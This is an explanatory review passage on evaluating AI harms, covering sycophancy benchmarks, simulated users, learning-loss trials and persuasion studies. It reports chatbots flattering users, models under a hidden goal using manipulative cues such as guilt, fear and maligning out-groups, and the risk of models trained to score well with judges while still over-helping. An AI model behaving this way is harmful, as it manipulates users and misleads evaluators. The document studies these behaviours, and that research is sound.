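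Shen and colleagues conclude that short tests overestimate safety, and that estimates settle only after about 20 days, or 140 turns. They found that the chatbots handled some risks, such as emotional dependence, poorly from the start. Other risks emerged later, particularly for simulated adolescents. One of these concerned "scaffolding", which means helping a child aged 7 to 13 work through a problem instead of solving it for them. By day 30, only a third of the scaffolding trials had an average score at least as high as on day one.

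The last figure does not by itself show that the chatbots got worse, because this measure would fall even if they didn't. Suppose a chatbot scores either 3 or 2 each day with equal probability. Half the trials start with a 3, and nearly all of their averages soon drop below 3. The other half start with a 2 and cannot average less. The share of trials whose average is at or above their starting score therefore falls from 100% to about 50% with no real decline. For the six models in the study, the share on day 30 was between 37.5% and 55.6%.

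A related problem is that a trial starting at 4, the top of the scale, falls below its starting score as soon as the chatbot gets a lower score, and its average can never return to 4. Shen and colleagues report that users with low vulnerability showed the slowest decline but the lowest share by day 30, and take this as a sign of delayed risk. But these users also received the safest responses, so many of their trials may have started near the top. Average scores for each day would show more clearly whether the chatbots' behaviour deteriorated.

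The averages over all 30 days don't have this problem. Chatbots scored lowest on cognitive trust, with a mean of about 2.64 out of 4. This measure covers scaffolding and whether a child learns when to doubt the chatbot. Results for learning were also weak in ImpactBench, but both findings come from simulations in which a language model played every user, including the three-year-olds. A simulated child's dependence on a chatbot is a prediction that still needs evidence from real children.

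### Whether simulated users behave like people

If the simulated user is unrealistic, even an accurate judge will be scoring unrealistic conversations. Pulipaka and colleagues tested how much the choice of simulator matters by rerunning 200 scenarios with three models playing the user. Sycophancy scores barely changed. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash failed 67% of the sycophancy scenarios with the weakest simulator and 72% with the strongest, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

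The scores for acknowledging the user's feelings changed sharply with the simulator. When instructed to put accuracy first, Gemini 3.8 Flash failed 40% of these scenarios with the weakest simulator and 63% with the strongest, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed 17% and 42%. The strongest simulator raised the emotional stakes and kept returning to painful feelings, which made a detached reply a more obvious failure. Failure rates on this part of the test therefore reflect both the assistant and the simulator. The sycophancy scores are more robust to the choice of simulator, although all three simulators could be unrealistic in the same way.

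*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) uses data from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Huang selected conversations in which the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed something the user believed, then had a simulator write its own version of the user's next message. Among real users who replied, 20.5% pushed back after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. The main simulator, one of OpenAI's GPT models, pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases.

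The simulator seemed to react mainly to whether the assistant was right:

| What the assistant did | Real users who pushed back | Simulated users who pushed back |
|---|---|---|
| Challenged the user, correctly | 19.3% | 21.1% |
| Challenged the user, incorrectly | 23.8% | 48.8% |
| Endorsed a correct belief | 7.2% | 16.2% |
| Endorsed an incorrect belief | 12.2% | 58.1% |

In one conversation, the user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole when seen from outside, and the assistant agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, but the simulator playing that user explained why it was wrong.

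This is a problem for tests of sycophancy, which need a user who insists on a false belief when the assistant is right. It could be worse for tests of learning, where the simulated student must lack knowledge that the model has. Huang cites other research that found a similar "curse of knowledge" in simulated pupils.

The result does not apply to every simulator. Another GPT model and two Claude models responded to disagreement more like real users did, though the Claude models pushed back much more often overall. Huang also used language models to label both pushback and correctness, and with one of two alternative judges, there was almost no difference in how the main simulator and real users responded to disagreement. Showing the simulator examples of real messages did not fix the problem. Telling it to use only knowledge the user had shown, and to react to whether the assistant agreed,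 partly helped.

FIGS and ImpactBench may avoid some of this because their simulators don't improvise everything. FIGS, for instance, instructs the simulated user never to back down merely because the assistant sounds confident. Such instructions make the pressure more reliable, but the researchers then choose how much pressure to apply, and their choice may be far from what real users apply.

### What people recognise as sycophancy

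A test with realistic users and a reliable judge can still define the behaviour poorly. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) bases its definition of sycophancy on how people perceive chatbots. The researchers began with 30 statements from dictionary definitions and earlier research. In three studies, 877 participants each read a conversation between a person and a chatbot, then rated how well such statements described the chatbot.

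Factor analysis, which finds groups of statements that people tend to rate alike, reduced the list to eight statements in three groups. The groups are uncritical agreement (such as supporting the user's viewpoint and not questioning their assumptions), obsequiousness (such as excessive flattery and eagerness to please) and excitement (enthusiasm about the conversation). Chatbots instructed to flatter and agree scored higher on all three than chatbots instructed to challenge the user, whether people or language models did the rating. The scale can therefore distinguish these extremes, but subtle sycophancy would be a harder test.

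The scale leaves out insincerity, which is central to the ordinary meaning of sycophancy. Several of the dictionaries define the word as insincere praise, but Rehani and colleagues dropped their statements about sincerity because these caused statistical problems and did not fit consistently with the rest. This may be sensible, since it isn't clear what it would mean for a chatbot to be sincere. However, the remaining statements measure agreeable and enthusiastic behaviour, which is sometimes harmless.

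The more important difference is how the two measures treat warmth. Participants who rated a chatbot as more sycophantic also tended to rate it as more empathetic, and higher excitement ratings were associated with more favourable opinions of it. Rehani and colleagues suggest that the warmth people want from AI may be part of what makes it sycophantic. FIGS scores warmth separately and counts coldness as a failure. An enthusiastic chatbot that firmly corrects its users could therefore pass FIGS and still get a raised score on the excitement part of the scale. Making that chatbot colder would improve its result on the scale but worsen its result on FIGS.

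The scale helps establish construct validity because it connects a score to something people recognise. But the participants were reading somebody else's conversation, so their ratings can't show whether a sycophantic chatbot would have changed their own beliefs, or whether they would have noticed.

### A proxy of a proxy

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language model benchmarks with a team of 29 experts. They found recurring problems with the concepts, tasks and scoring methods that undermine the conclusions people draw from the results. According to MIT Media Lab, many of the reviewed benchmarks lacked precise definitions of their core concepts, and only 16.0% included any statistical testing.

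*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) examined 210 safety benchmarks and described a "proxy-of-a-proxy" structure. Researchers first replace an abstract idea of safety with a set of scenarios, then replace the outcomes of those scenarios with a number. In a test of missed learning, the harm might be that a pupil never learns to build an argument. The scenario stands in for the pupil's schoolwork, and the judge's verdict on whether the assistant wrote an essay stands in for what the pupil learned. An error at either step can disconnect the score from the harm.

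Yu and colleagues found that 68% of the benchmarks used isolated single-turn interactions, and 79% relied mainly or only on the share of tests that a model passed or failed. ImpactBench uses multi-turn conversations but keeps pass-or-fail verdicts, so calling a user by a pet name and writing a student's whole essay each count equally as one failed test. FIGS distinguishes degrees of severity, but a judge's rating of how badly an assistant behaved does not measure how badly it affected somebody.

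Yu and colleagues also point out that halving a toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm to users. They recommend combining a benchmark's failure rate with an estimate of how often the situation arises:

estimated exposure = failure rate × share of real queries of that type

In one example, a model refused 97.8% of harmful requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity, so its failure rates were 2.2% and 4.9%. Such requests made up about 5 and 14 in every 10,000 real queries, which puts the estimated exposure at about 1 and 7 in every 100,000 queries. Exposure is more than six times as high for hate or toxicity as for self-harm, although the failure rate is only about twice as high.

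The same calculation could help measure the loss of skills, because students ask for homework help far more often than they describe a crisis. It would need a realistic failure rate, because multiplying ImpactBench's results under pressure by the number of ordinary homework questions would probably exaggerate the exposure. Even then, the calculation would only estimate how many students receive too much help, and some of them may still learn well.

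### The case for testing behaviour

Even if most of these criticisms are correct, there is still a good argument for behavioural tests, because they are cheap and repeatable and can be run before a model is released.

Pulipaka and colleagues show how useful this can be when a developer wants to change a model's behaviour. They instructed eight models to put accuracy first, and sycophancy fell in all of them. Gemini 3.8 Flash's failure rate on the sycophancy scenarios fell from 64.4% to 7.4%, but its rate of failing to acknowledge users' feelings rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. With a third set of instructions that asked for both honesty and proportionate warmth, the two failure rates were 24.9% and 0.9%. The researchers wrote these instructions with their own scoring rules in mind, so the improvement may not carry over to other tests. But a developer could discover that a change makes a model colder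 before releasing it to users.

Overall scores are repeatable, but verdicts on individual conversations often are not. When the FIGS researchers ran 200 scenarios three times each, only about half to two-thirds of the 100 sycophancy scenarios got the same pass-or-fail verdict every time, depending on the assistant. These changes mostly cancelled out, so each assistant's overall sycophancy rate varied by only 3 to 5 points, and the ranking of the three assistants never changed. A developer can therefore have some confidence in a large difference between two versions of a model, but very little in a single alarming transcript.

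A behavioural test, such as Google DeepMind's count of manipulative cues in conversations, may be enough by itself to measure process harm. But a developer who wants to use a learning score to protect pupils needs evidence that changes that improve the score also tend to improve what pupils can do on their own, which is the idea behind trial-level surrogacy.

Such evidence could also go out of date if developers train models to do well on the test. A model might learn to ask for a student's ideas in a way that scores well with the judge, then give so many hints that the student has nothing left to work out. Pulipaka and colleagues warn that such training would cause the way their judge applies the rules to drift away from the real behaviour. They therefore released FIGS for evaluation only and advise against using it as a training target.

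## Skill experiments that take the AI away

Researchers test how using AI affects what people can do alone by randomly assigning them to practise a task with or without it, then giving everyone the same unassisted test. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference in scores is probably due to the AI rather than to the kind of person who chooses to use it.

Some experiments also test people beforehand, so researchers can see whether anyone got worse. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* tested participants without AI before and after they practiced logic puzzles, and let them ask for help during the practice.

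### A chatbot and a guided tutor in Turkish classrooms

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind with nearly 1,000 pupils at a high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. They reported it in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, which the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*.

The pupils had four 90-minute maths sessions. In each one, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils worked through practice problems, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem. The practice and exam scores both counted towards the pupils' grades, so they had a reason to try.

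Classes differed only in what pupils could use during practice. One group had their notes and textbook. A second group also had GPT Base, a chatbot much like ChatGPT that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The last group had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but was given the correct solutions, teachers' advice on common mistakes, and an instruction to give hints without revealing the answer.

Pupils without AI averaged 28% on the practice problems. GPT Base raised practice scores by 13.7 percentage points, a relative increase of 48%, and GPT Tutor raised them by 36.1 points, or 127%. In the exam, pupils who had practised without AI averaged 32%. Those who had practised with GPT Base scored 5.4 points lower, a relative decrease of 17%. Those who had used GPT Tutor scored 0.4 points lower, which was not a statistically significant difference.

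The 17% fall is uncertain. The paper's standard error implies a 95% confidence interval for the loss of about 1 to 10 points, or 3% to 30% of the average exam score without AI. For GPT Tutor, the interval runs from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 2. The tutor more than doubled practice scores but had no detectable benefit in the exam.

Assisted performance is therefore a misleading proxy for skill. A school that compared only practice scores would have concluded that both tools helped, and that even the ordinary chatbot was much better than a textbook. AI also appeared to narrow the gap between strong and weak pupils in the practice scores, but Bastani and colleagues found no significant narrowing in the exam.

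Asking the pupils would not have corrected the mistake, because those who used GPT Base did not think they had learned less than the others, and those who used GPT Tutor wrongly thought they had done better in the exam.

GPT Base may have harmed pupils by teaching them wrong methods, since it answered the practice problems correctly only 51% of the time, or by letting them copy answers without working through the problems. To separate these explanations, the researchers checked whether pupils did worse in the exam on the topics where the chatbot made more mistakes. Its mistakes badly hurt pupils' practice scores, but errors of logic, the most common kind, had no clear effect on the matching exam problems. Copying is the better explanation, which also fits with "What is the answer?" being the message pupils sent to GPT Base most often.

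### When AI helps people learn

GPT Tutor avoided most of the harm. Unlike GPT Base, it had the correct solutions and was instructed to withhold them, so either difference could explain the result. The analysis of errors suggests that withholding answers mattered more, but to confirm this, researchers would need to test a chatbot that always gives the correct answer on request.

Other trials of tutoring have had better results. In *GPT-4 as a Homework Tutor Can Improve Student Engagement and Learning Outcomes*, Vanzo (2025) replaced ordinary homework with GPT-4 sessions for some students in four high-school classes. Those students learned at least as much as the others, and one group learned significantly more. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, an experiment with 274 participants, those given maths help written by ChatGPT improved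 by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those given no help.

Ordinary access to AI can also help. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates learn a new topic with or without AI. Access raised test scores by 0.25 standard deviations, and the gain was still there a week later. That gain is slightly larger than the harm from GPT Base, about 0.19 standard deviations.

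The two results may be compatible. The undergraduates who had AI spent less time writing their essays and more time looking for information. The test seems to have measured their knowledge of the topic, not the writing that AI did for them. In the Turkish classrooms, pupils could use AI for the same kind of problem-solving that the exam required. If this explanation is right, the undergraduates who had AI might have done worse on a test of writing without it.

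### How programmers used an assistant

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes the Anthropic coding trial in more detail. The 52 programmers had 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) for running several operations at once. None of them had used Trio before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI.

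The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, and the group without it averaged 67%. The paper reports the gap as 17%, but also as 4.15 of the quiz's 27 points, which is 15%. This discrepancy doesn't affect the conclusion. The group with AI was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. However, everyone in that group finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

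Mistakes may have helped the unassisted group learn. The median programmer in that group ran into three errors, compared with one in the group with AI. Many of the extra errors came from misusing Trio, and fixing them required understanding the concepts in the quiz. This fits the finding that the groups differed most on questions about diagnosing errors.

Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the assisted programmers by how they had used the AI:

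| Pattern of use | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly had the AI fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
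| Had the AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

Weighted by the number of people, these scores average about 33% for the first three patterns and 69% for the other three. About half of the assisted programmers therefore did as well as people without AI, and the rest did far worse.

These results don't establish that asking for explanations protects learning, because the groups are tiny and the programmers chose how to use the assistant. Someone who already understood similar libraries may have been more likely to ask about concepts, and would probably have scored well anyway.

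In an early pilot of the trial, 35% of participants told to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after stricter warnings. Shen and Tamkin then moved to another recruitment platform and used screen recordings to check for AI use. Such cheating would usually make the two groups look more alike, so an online trial that only asks people not to use AI may underestimate the harm.

### Giving up on fractions

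Liu tested skills that most adults already have to some degree. In the first of three experiments, participants worked through 15 fraction problems. One group had an AI assistant for the first 12. It was preloaded with the solutions, so participants could type "answer?" to get the answer. The assistant then disappeared without warning. On the last three problems, this group solved 57% and the group without AI solved 74%. Participants could also skip problems without penalty, and Liu uses the skip rate as a measure of persistence. The AI group skipped 20% of the last three problems and the other group skipped 11%.

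These differences are probably too large. To remove people who couldn't do fractions, Liu excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the assistant could pass by copying its answers. This rule and an attention check removed 26% of the group without AI but only 3% of the AI group. The people left in the group without AI were therefore probably better at fractions to begin with than those left in the AI group.

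The second experiment corrected this by screening people with three easy problems before anyone had AI. The group without AI also had a sidebar, showing solutions they had already seen, so that both groups lost a sidebar before the test. Among the 585 people who remained, the gap in problems solved was 6 percentage points (71% against 77%), down from 17 but still statistically significant. The AI group skipped 10% of the problems and the other group 7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

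A third experiment, with 168 people in the analysis, tested reading comprehension. Those who had used AI solved 76% of the test questions and skipped 8%, while the others solved 89% and skipped 1%. Across the three experiments, the evidence that people do worse after losing the AI is fairly consistent. There is weaker evidence that they give up more easily, because the largest experiment didn't clearly show it.

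Skipping is also an ambiguous measure of persistence. Participants were paid the same amount whether or not they solved anything, so some may have skipped because they were annoyed at losing the assistant or just wanted to finish. A pupil in a graded exam has more reason to keep trying.

After the second experiment, Liu asked people in the AI group how they had mainly used the assistant:

| Group | People | Test problems solved | Test problems skipped |
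|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| Asked for hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Reported not using the AI | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| Had no access to AI | 277 | 77% | 7% |

People who asked for hints did about as well as those who never had AI, and most of the harm was among people who asked for answers. But Liu did not randomise how people used the assistant, and warns that this may not have caused the differences. All four groups had done about equally well on the three easy problems, which is some evidence that they started with similar skill.

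People who had access to the assistant but didn't use it solved 89% of the test problems, compared with 77% for people who had no access. Both groups practised without AI, so the assistant can't easily explain the difference, which is too large to confidently put down to chance. The people who didn't use the assistant were probably more motivated or more able in ways that the three easy problems did not detect. The same could be true of people who asked for hints, which is a reason to doubt that the hints explain their results. A better test would randomly assign people to an assistant that gives only hints or one that gives only answers.

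### Which skills pilots keep

Professionals who learned a skill thoroughly years ago may keep it longer than learners do. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots had flown an average of nearly 18,000 hours, mostly in highly automated aircraft. The researchers switched off different parts of the automation and counted the pilots' mistakes.

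The pilots could still control the plane by hand, even though only two of the 16 said they ever practised with all the automation off. On a manual approach to landing, they met every altitude target and nearly every speed target. They had more trouble when they had to navigate with older radio equipment instead of the flight computer. They could operate the equipment, but several lost track of where they were or what came next. Four failed to set the course for the final approach, three descended below the minimum safe altitude, and only one completed the whole exercise without a significant error.

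The pattern matches a 1971 study that Casner and colleagues describe, in which pilots stopped flying for four months. Their hand-eye skills held up well, but their memory for procedures and their awareness of the plane's position got worse.

Attention may matter as well as practice. During the test, the researchers regularly asked pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (r = 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots can keep these skills by actively following what the automation does. However, pilots whose skills were weaker for some other reason might also have been less attentive.

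The study has no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group that flew without automation. All 16 said they had received considerable training in the older navigation method, so some decline is likely, but the study can't show how much. It also doesn't show that the automation made flying less safe overall.

### Tests with planted errors

Casner and colleagues also planted faults in the pilots' instruments and disabled the system that would have warned them. When one altimeter began to give false readings, every pilot remarked that something was wrong, but five of the 16 did not compare it with the others in the cockpit, and all five strayed from their assigned altitude.

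Researchers can run a similar test on people while they use AI by making some of its advice wrong. This measures whether people defer to incorrect advice, which an unassisted test does not measure. For example, a nurse may be able to assess a patient well alone but defer to an AI system's incorrect assessment that the patient is fine.

In *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) tested three kinds of AI support for recognising patient emergencies, using combinations of recommendations and explanations. According to *Study offers insights on using AI in health care*, a summary by AONL, an association of nurse leaders, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses judged how likely patients were to need urgent care. Accurate AI predictions improved their performance by 50% to 60%, but inaccurate ones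 made it fall sharply. In Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings*, Morey argues that because no algorithm is perfect, the people and the AI together have to be able to cope when the AI performs badly.

Whether such a tool helps overall depends on how often it is wrong:

average change in accuracy = (1 − *e*) × *G* − *e* × *L*

*e* is the share of cases in which the AI is wrong, *G* is how much people gain when it is right, and *L* is how much they lose when it is wrong. Suppose good advice raises a nurse's accuracy by 10 percentage points and bad advice lowers it by 30. The tool does more harm than good if it is wrong in more than a quarter of cases, since 10 ÷ (10 + 30) = 0.25. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious, although missing an emergency is usually worse than raising a false alarm.

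Even correct AI advice may help only a little. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 medical students. Misleading AI explanations made their diagnoses significantly less accurate, but correct explanations were not significantly better than none. The trial could have been too small to detect a modest benefit from correct explanations.

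Planted-error tests need to include good advice as well, because a nurse who rejected everything the AI recommended would catch every error and get no benefit from the tool. The error rate also matters, because if a quarter of the advice in a test is wrong, people may become suspicious and check more carefully than they would with a system that fails once a month.

A single test of this kind measures how much people rely on the AI, not whether they have lost skill. They may follow bad advice because they are in a hurry or never knew enough to question it.

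### What short trials leave out

The AI trials mostly measured what people failed to learn while using AI. The Turkish pupils were revising recently taught maths, and the programmers were learning an unfamiliar library. Anthropic describes the programmers as mostly junior, although more than half had been coding for at least seven years. Shen and Tamkin found that programmers who used AI scored lower on average at every level of experience.

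Liu's second experiment comes closer to measuring deskilling because it has an earlier score for each person. People who asked the AI for answers scored 11 percentage points lower on the final test than on the easy problems at the start, while people without AI scored one point higher. Adults are unlikely to forget how to do fractions in 15 minutes, so those who asked for answers had probably practiced less that day or were less willing to make an effort once the assistant was gone. Evidence about experienced doctors' performance comes mainly from workplaces.

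Most of the tests also came straight after practice, and Liu doesn't know whether the effect would last for hours or days. An immediate test score is a proxy for lasting skill. A pupil who falls slightly behind in one lesson may catch up in the next, but small losses could also build up if the pupil uses AI in every lesson.

Shen and Tamkin expect larger skill losses with AI agents that write and run code with less human involvement, because their participants at least had to formulate questions. This is plausible for someone who wants to learn a library. But if agents come to do most of the coding, knowing the details of a library may matter less than being able to judge whether the finished program works.

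### Signs that a developer could monitor

Developers can look for behaviour that was associated with poor learning in these experiments, since they can't give millions of users an exam. One candidate is the share of requests for a direct answer, which is easy to measure in usage records. Liu found lower scores among people who relied on the AI for answers or complete code, as did Shen and Tamkin. GPT Tutor provides some evidence that the link is causal, since it did not give answers and largely avoided the harm.

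The coding trial also shows how this measure could go wrong. The two programmers with the highest average score began by asking the AI to write code, so they would have looked like the weakest learners until they asked follow-up questions. The group with the lowest average mostly asked it to check or fix code they already had. A better measure might record whether people ask for an explanation after receiving an answer, or try to fix an error before asking for help. Recording whether they type or paste the AI's code seems less useful, because this made no notable difference to quiz scores.

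Usage records also don't show what a person already knows. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that current systems for tracking AI adoption mostly capture how people use existing skills, and reveal much less about whether they are forming new ones. A trainee accountant who asks for a finished spreadsheet may miss the chance to learn how to build it, even though an experienced accountant could send the same request and lose nothing.

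Records of practice may help to separate these cases. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, between 2018 and 2025. It looked for a pattern in their practice records that might show whether AI was replacing practice. A stronger pattern was associated with slower improvement among most users, but not among those who appeared on the rosters of two major programming competitions. Among users who joined the site in the AI era and reached one of these competitions, a larger shift towards the pattern was associated with better performance without AI.

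These are correlations, and people who reach a major competition are unusually skilled and motivated, so the same behaviour may be a warning sign in one group and harmless in another. Before using it as a warning sign, a developer would need to check it against unassisted tests for each kind of user, such as schoolchildren and professional programmers.

Other possible proxy measures are how often people skip problems after losing the AI and how often they accept deliberately wrong advice. Both require a test, though it could be short. A tutoring app could tell pupils in advance that it will withdraw its help for three problems a week, then record how many they solve and skip. This would measure skill more directly than counting requests, if the pupils didn't use another chatbot.

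## Persuasion and manipulation experiments with human participants

Persuasion experiments assign people at random, as the skill trials do, but compare their beliefs and choices instead of test scores. A change of mind alone doesn't show manipulation, so researchers also need evidence about the method, such as false claims or a hidden sponsor.

### How Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro

Akbulut and colleagues measured both the methods of manipulation and their effects on participants. They ran nine studies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, one for each combination of three domains (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India). The 10,101 participants came from websites that pay people for small tasks.

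Participants first rated a belief from 0 to 100, such as their support for letting police use live facial recognition in public. About a third then read a set of information cards, and the rest had at least five exchanges with the chatbot. The cards and the chatbot each favoured one side, so the comparison measures how much more persuasive the chatbot was than one-sided cards, not than no persuasion at all.

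The chatbot had a hidden goal under both explicit and non-explicit steering. Under explicit steering, it was instructed to use specific manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt. Under non-explicit steering, it was not instructed to use these cues, and it was told not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation.

Participants then rated their belief again and had two chances to act on it. In the policy studies, they could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus (£3 in the UK) to a campaign group. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary £1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one, and could then ask to see a financial adviser and stake a small bonus on their plan. In the health studies, they chose between two supplements for a problem such as poor sleep, and could ask to consult a health adviser or give up some of their bonus for a trial supply. The researchers had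 invented the campaign groups, funds and supplements, and told participants so at the end.

A belief counted as "flipped" if the person started on the opposite side from the chatbot or cards and crossed the midpoint. It counted as "strengthened" if the person was neutral or already on the same side and moved at least halfway to that end of the scale. The paper's counts give these shares:

| Outcome | Cards | Chatbot, non-explicit steering | Chatbot, explicit steering |
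|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: belief flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: signed petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: belief strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: belief flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: asked for adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Finance: staked bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: belief strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
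| Health: belief flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: asked for adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: paid for trial supply | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Akbulut and colleagues report their results as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who did not:

odds ratio = odds with the chatbot ÷ odds with the cards

In finance, 316 of the 644 people under explicit steering (49%) strengthened their belief, compared with 99 of the 588 who read the cards (17%). People under explicit steering were therefore about three times as likely to strengthen their belief. The odds ratio is larger, at about 4.76, because it compares the number who strengthened their belief with the number who didn't in each group: (316 ÷ 328) ÷ (99 ÷ 489). An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference.

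In policy and finance, the chatbot changed beliefs more than the cards did, but its effect on what people did was weaker than its effect on beliefs. It got more people to sign petitions, but the rise in donations could have been due to chance. In finance, more people staked their bonus, but this is an ambiguous sign of manipulation because someone who has learned more about two funds may reasonably feel more confident in their choice. In health, the chatbot had no clear effect on either kind of commitment.

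### Manipulative cues and changed minds

To measure propensity, an LLM judge searched the policy conversations for eight cues: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform, maligning an out-group, casting doubt on the person's own perception, and casting doubt on the people and institutions around them. The judge correctly classified 95% of clear examples but only 57% of a deliberately difficult set.

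The chatbot used at least one cue in 30.3% of its responses under explicit steering and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering. The 8.8% rate shows that a hidden goal alone can produce some manipulative behaviour, even when the instructions forbid deception.

None of the four policy outcomes differed significantly between the two kinds of steering. If these cues were an important cause of changed minds, the first group should have changed theirs much more often. Across all three domains, explicit steering did significantly better on only three of the 12 outcomes, all changes of belief in finance or health. The researchers counted cues only in the policy studies, so they can't say whether cues explain those three differences.

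The cues may still have had a modest effect. Beliefs about policy flipped for 49% of people under explicit steering and 46% under non-explicit steering, and the counts imply a 95% confidence interval of about −3 to +9 percentage points for the difference. The instructions also differed in more than one way, because only the non-explicit set forbade deception. A cleaner test would vary one cue at a time and leave everything else the same.

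The individual cues had mixed associations with the outcomes. People were less likely to change their beliefs or act as the chatbot wanted when it appealed to fear or guilt. They were more likely to change their beliefs when it maligned an out-group or cast doubt on sources such as the news media.

These correlations are exploratory. Akbulut and colleagues tested many pairs of cues and outcomes without correcting for the number of tests, so some may look significant by chance, and they revised the results after finding an error in their data filtering. The direction of causation is also unclear. A chatbot might appeal to fear mainly when a person is already resisting, which would make these appeals look counterproductive even if they worked.

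Even so, the results are a serious problem for using cue counts as a proxy for outcome harm. A model trained to stop appealing to fear might still blame immigrants or tell people to distrust the news. Its cue count would fall, but it might change as many minds as before.

Cue counts are still useful for measuring process harm, so the 8.8% figure matters whether or not those responses persuaded anyone. The count is probably incomplete, because the list has no general category for false statements or for leaving out important facts.

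Counting cues in simulated conversations would be cheaper but could exaggerate how often they occur. When a language model played the participant, the cue rates were 64.5% under explicit steering and 22.3% under non-explicit steering, both more than double the rates with real people. Akbulut and colleagues attribute this to differences in how real and simulated participants interact with the chatbot.

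### Differences between domains and countries

A developer that tested Gemini only on health would have concluded that it was hardly more persuasive than a set of cards. With non-explicit steering, it was worse than the cards at strengthening beliefs (odds ratio 0.73, 95% confidence interval 0.58 to 0.93). The model's safety training may have kept it close to the information in its instructions when discussing health. With the same steering, participants rated its helpfulness at 2.7 out of 5 in health and 4.3 in policy.

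The cards also account for part of the gap between domains. They strengthened beliefs for 58% of people in health but only 17% in finance, perhaps because the researchers presented the health cards as reviews from a focus group. The explicitly steered chatbot strengthened beliefs for a larger share of people in health (59%) than in finance (49%), but its odds ratio relative to the cards was 1.04 in health and 4.76 in finance. Finance therefore looks like the riskiest domain relative to these cards, but a different set could change the ranking.

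Results also varied by country. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the UK and the US differed from each other in five of 12. In policy and health, people in India strengthened their beliefs less often but were more willing to sign up or pay, and measuring only beliefs would have missed that greater willingness.

The country comparison is weaker evidence about AI than it appears, because it combines people who used the chatbot with people who read the cards. Participants in India may respond differently to this kind of study whether they use a chatbot or read cards. The policies also differed. They included farm subsidies in India and tax on private schools in the UK. To show that the chatbot's own effect varies by country, researchers would need to compare its advantage over the cards in each one.

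Akbulut and colleagues recommend testing a model in the domains and places where people will use it. The results by domain support this well, and testing by country is a reasonable precaution. Such testing would be expensive for a general-purpose chatbot, which people may use for almost anything, almost anywhere.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested other explanations for why chatbots change minds. In three experiments, 76,977 people in the UK discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. The researchers measured how far people's agreement with a statement moved, on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

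A conversation with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message it wrote. Larger models were also more persuasive, gaining about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that were thought to be the same size differed by 3.5 points, so how a developer trains a model after its initial training can matter more than its size.

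The researchers then built a second model to predict which of at least 12 candidate replies would be most persuasive. Choosing replies this way raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as one version of GPT-4o, so developers can't assume that only the largest models need testing. Giving the chatbot personal information about the user added less than half a point on average, despite widespread fears about personalized messages.

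Providing facts and evidence was the most persuasive of eight strategies. It moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Some psychological strategies, such as reframing an issue around the person's moral values, did worse than the simple instruction. Strategies that led the chatbot to make more checkable claims tended to be more persuasive, and each extra claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points.

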